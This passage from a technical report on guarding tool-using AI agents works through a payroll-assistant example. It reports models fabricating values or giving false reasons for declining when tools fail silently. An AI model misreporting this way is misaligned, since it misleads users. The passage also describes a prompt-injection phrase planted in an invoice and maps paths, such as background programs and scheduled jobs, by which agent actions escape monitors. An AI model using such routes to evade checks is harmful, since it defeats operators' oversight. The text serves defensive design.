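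A tool may also return nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, 2026) tested models on 1,024 tasks in which a tool always failed. When the tool reported an error, no model invented a value or gave a false reason for declining to answer. When the tool reported success but returned an unusable value, such as an empty, outdated or garbled one, the rate of these two errors reached 45.3%. Requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.9%.

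The approved-accountant lookup should return "failed" when its database is down, rather than an empty list marked "success", so that the operator's rule for failed checks applies.

The guard should also treat text that a tool retrieves as data, not as instructions. An invoice that contains the words "this recipient is pre-approved" is evidence only that somebody wrote those words. Asking a model to ignore such text is weak protection, as She and colleagues found even with harmless passages. It is safer for tools to return only a few fixed fields, such as "approved: no" and "account numbers: 5". The tenant's rules are an exception because the guard has to follow them, so the operator must control who can edit them.

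### Actions the guard never receives

A guard can't stop an action that bypasses its checkpoint. Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure how often this happens. They list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. Besides making an ordinary tool call, an agent can open a network connection directly, start a program that keeps running in the background, or schedule a job for later.

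For each path, they worked out whether controls in different positions would check the action, miss it or prevent it by closing the path altogether. The table leaves out paths where the answer depends on how the operator sets up the system:

| Where the control sits | Paths checked, out of 15 | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway for tools reached over the web | 1 | The content of the tool call |
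| A gateway for all tool servers, with direct network connections blocked | 3, plus 1 prevented | The content of the tool call |
| Inside the software that runs the agent | 5 | The call's arguments and, in some versions, the tool's name and the session |
| In the operating system's kernel, its innermost layer | 13 | File names and network addresses, but not the content or which tool the agent used |

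No control outside the kernel receives actions taken through five paths, including background programs and scheduled jobs, so combining a gateway with a control inside the agent's software doesn't help. A kernel control receives most of these actions, but it could detect that the payroll assistant had contacted a mail server without detecting the account numbers in the email.

Toyoda and colleagues then replayed 15 fixed actions and compared each control's records with what a separate sensor recorded in the kernel. With a gateway and the agent software's own permission checks both running, the system checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files and reading credentials, went ahead unchecked. A kernel control called ActPlane missed all seven tool calls but checked seven of the other eight actions. Nobody tested the two setups together, but combined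 they would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

ActPlane's result is well below what the table suggests for a kernel control, because a control has to monitor the right events as well as be in the right place. The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the table's entries for the other 11 come from analysis, not measurement. An action counts as "checked" if the control received it, even if its decision was wrong.

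A product's settings can leave a similar gap. According to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, the PII filter in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails doesn't examine the values that a model passes to a tool, or the results that the application returns to the model. The text of the payroll email is a value passed to a tool, so the filter could hide the account numbers in the assistant's reply to the user but leave all five in the email to the accountant, unless a developer sent the email's text to a separate check.

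Removing an unchecked way to send data is often easier than adding a check to it. A payroll assistant doesn't need to run scripts or open its own network connections, so the operator can remove both abilities and leave the email tool, which the guardrail checks, as the only way to send anything.

### Extra copies of private data

The guard also creates a privacy risk. The PII detector, the intent classifier and the guard model may each read all five account numbers when checking the payroll summary, and each may keep a log. If an outside company runs the detector, the numbers leave the employer before the guard decides whether to allow it. Employer B, which bans sending account numbers by email, may not have agreed to this.

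*BodhiPromptShield* (2026) lists service logs, search requests, an agent's stored memory and outside services among the places where such text can leak. Masking the message doesn't necessarily mask the logs. Amazon Bedrock's optional log of requests to the model keeps the original request even when the filter has masked the personal data. Each finding that the filter returns also contains the original value, which AWS includes deliberately so that the customer's software can use it. Google's Model Armor, a similar service, has optional logs that include the prompt and response, or the tool calls and their results, according to Google Cloud's *Configure logging*. The guard's own code can leak data too, as when one of EVOLVE's tools copied genetic data into a log file.

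An operator can reduce the number of copies by running the PII detector first, on its own servers, and replacing each account number with a label such as "account 1" before any other tool reads the email. The policy checker needs only the tenant, the recipient and the fact that the email contains five account numbers. With the times used earlier, running the detector first takes 20 + 200 + 100 = 320 ms in total, only 20 ms longer than running all the tools at once. Any account number the detector misses still reaches the other tools.

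The log can record each finding's type and position without its value. If an auditor needs to tell whether two emails contained the same account number, the software can also store a code computed from the number with a secret key. If the code were computed without a key, somebody who obtained the log could compute it for all 100 million possible eight-digit numbers and look for a match.

If a log omits the original text, the operator can't find out which account numbers the detector missed. One compromise is to keep the full text of a small random sample for a short time, with each employer's agreement, and let only a few reviewers read it.
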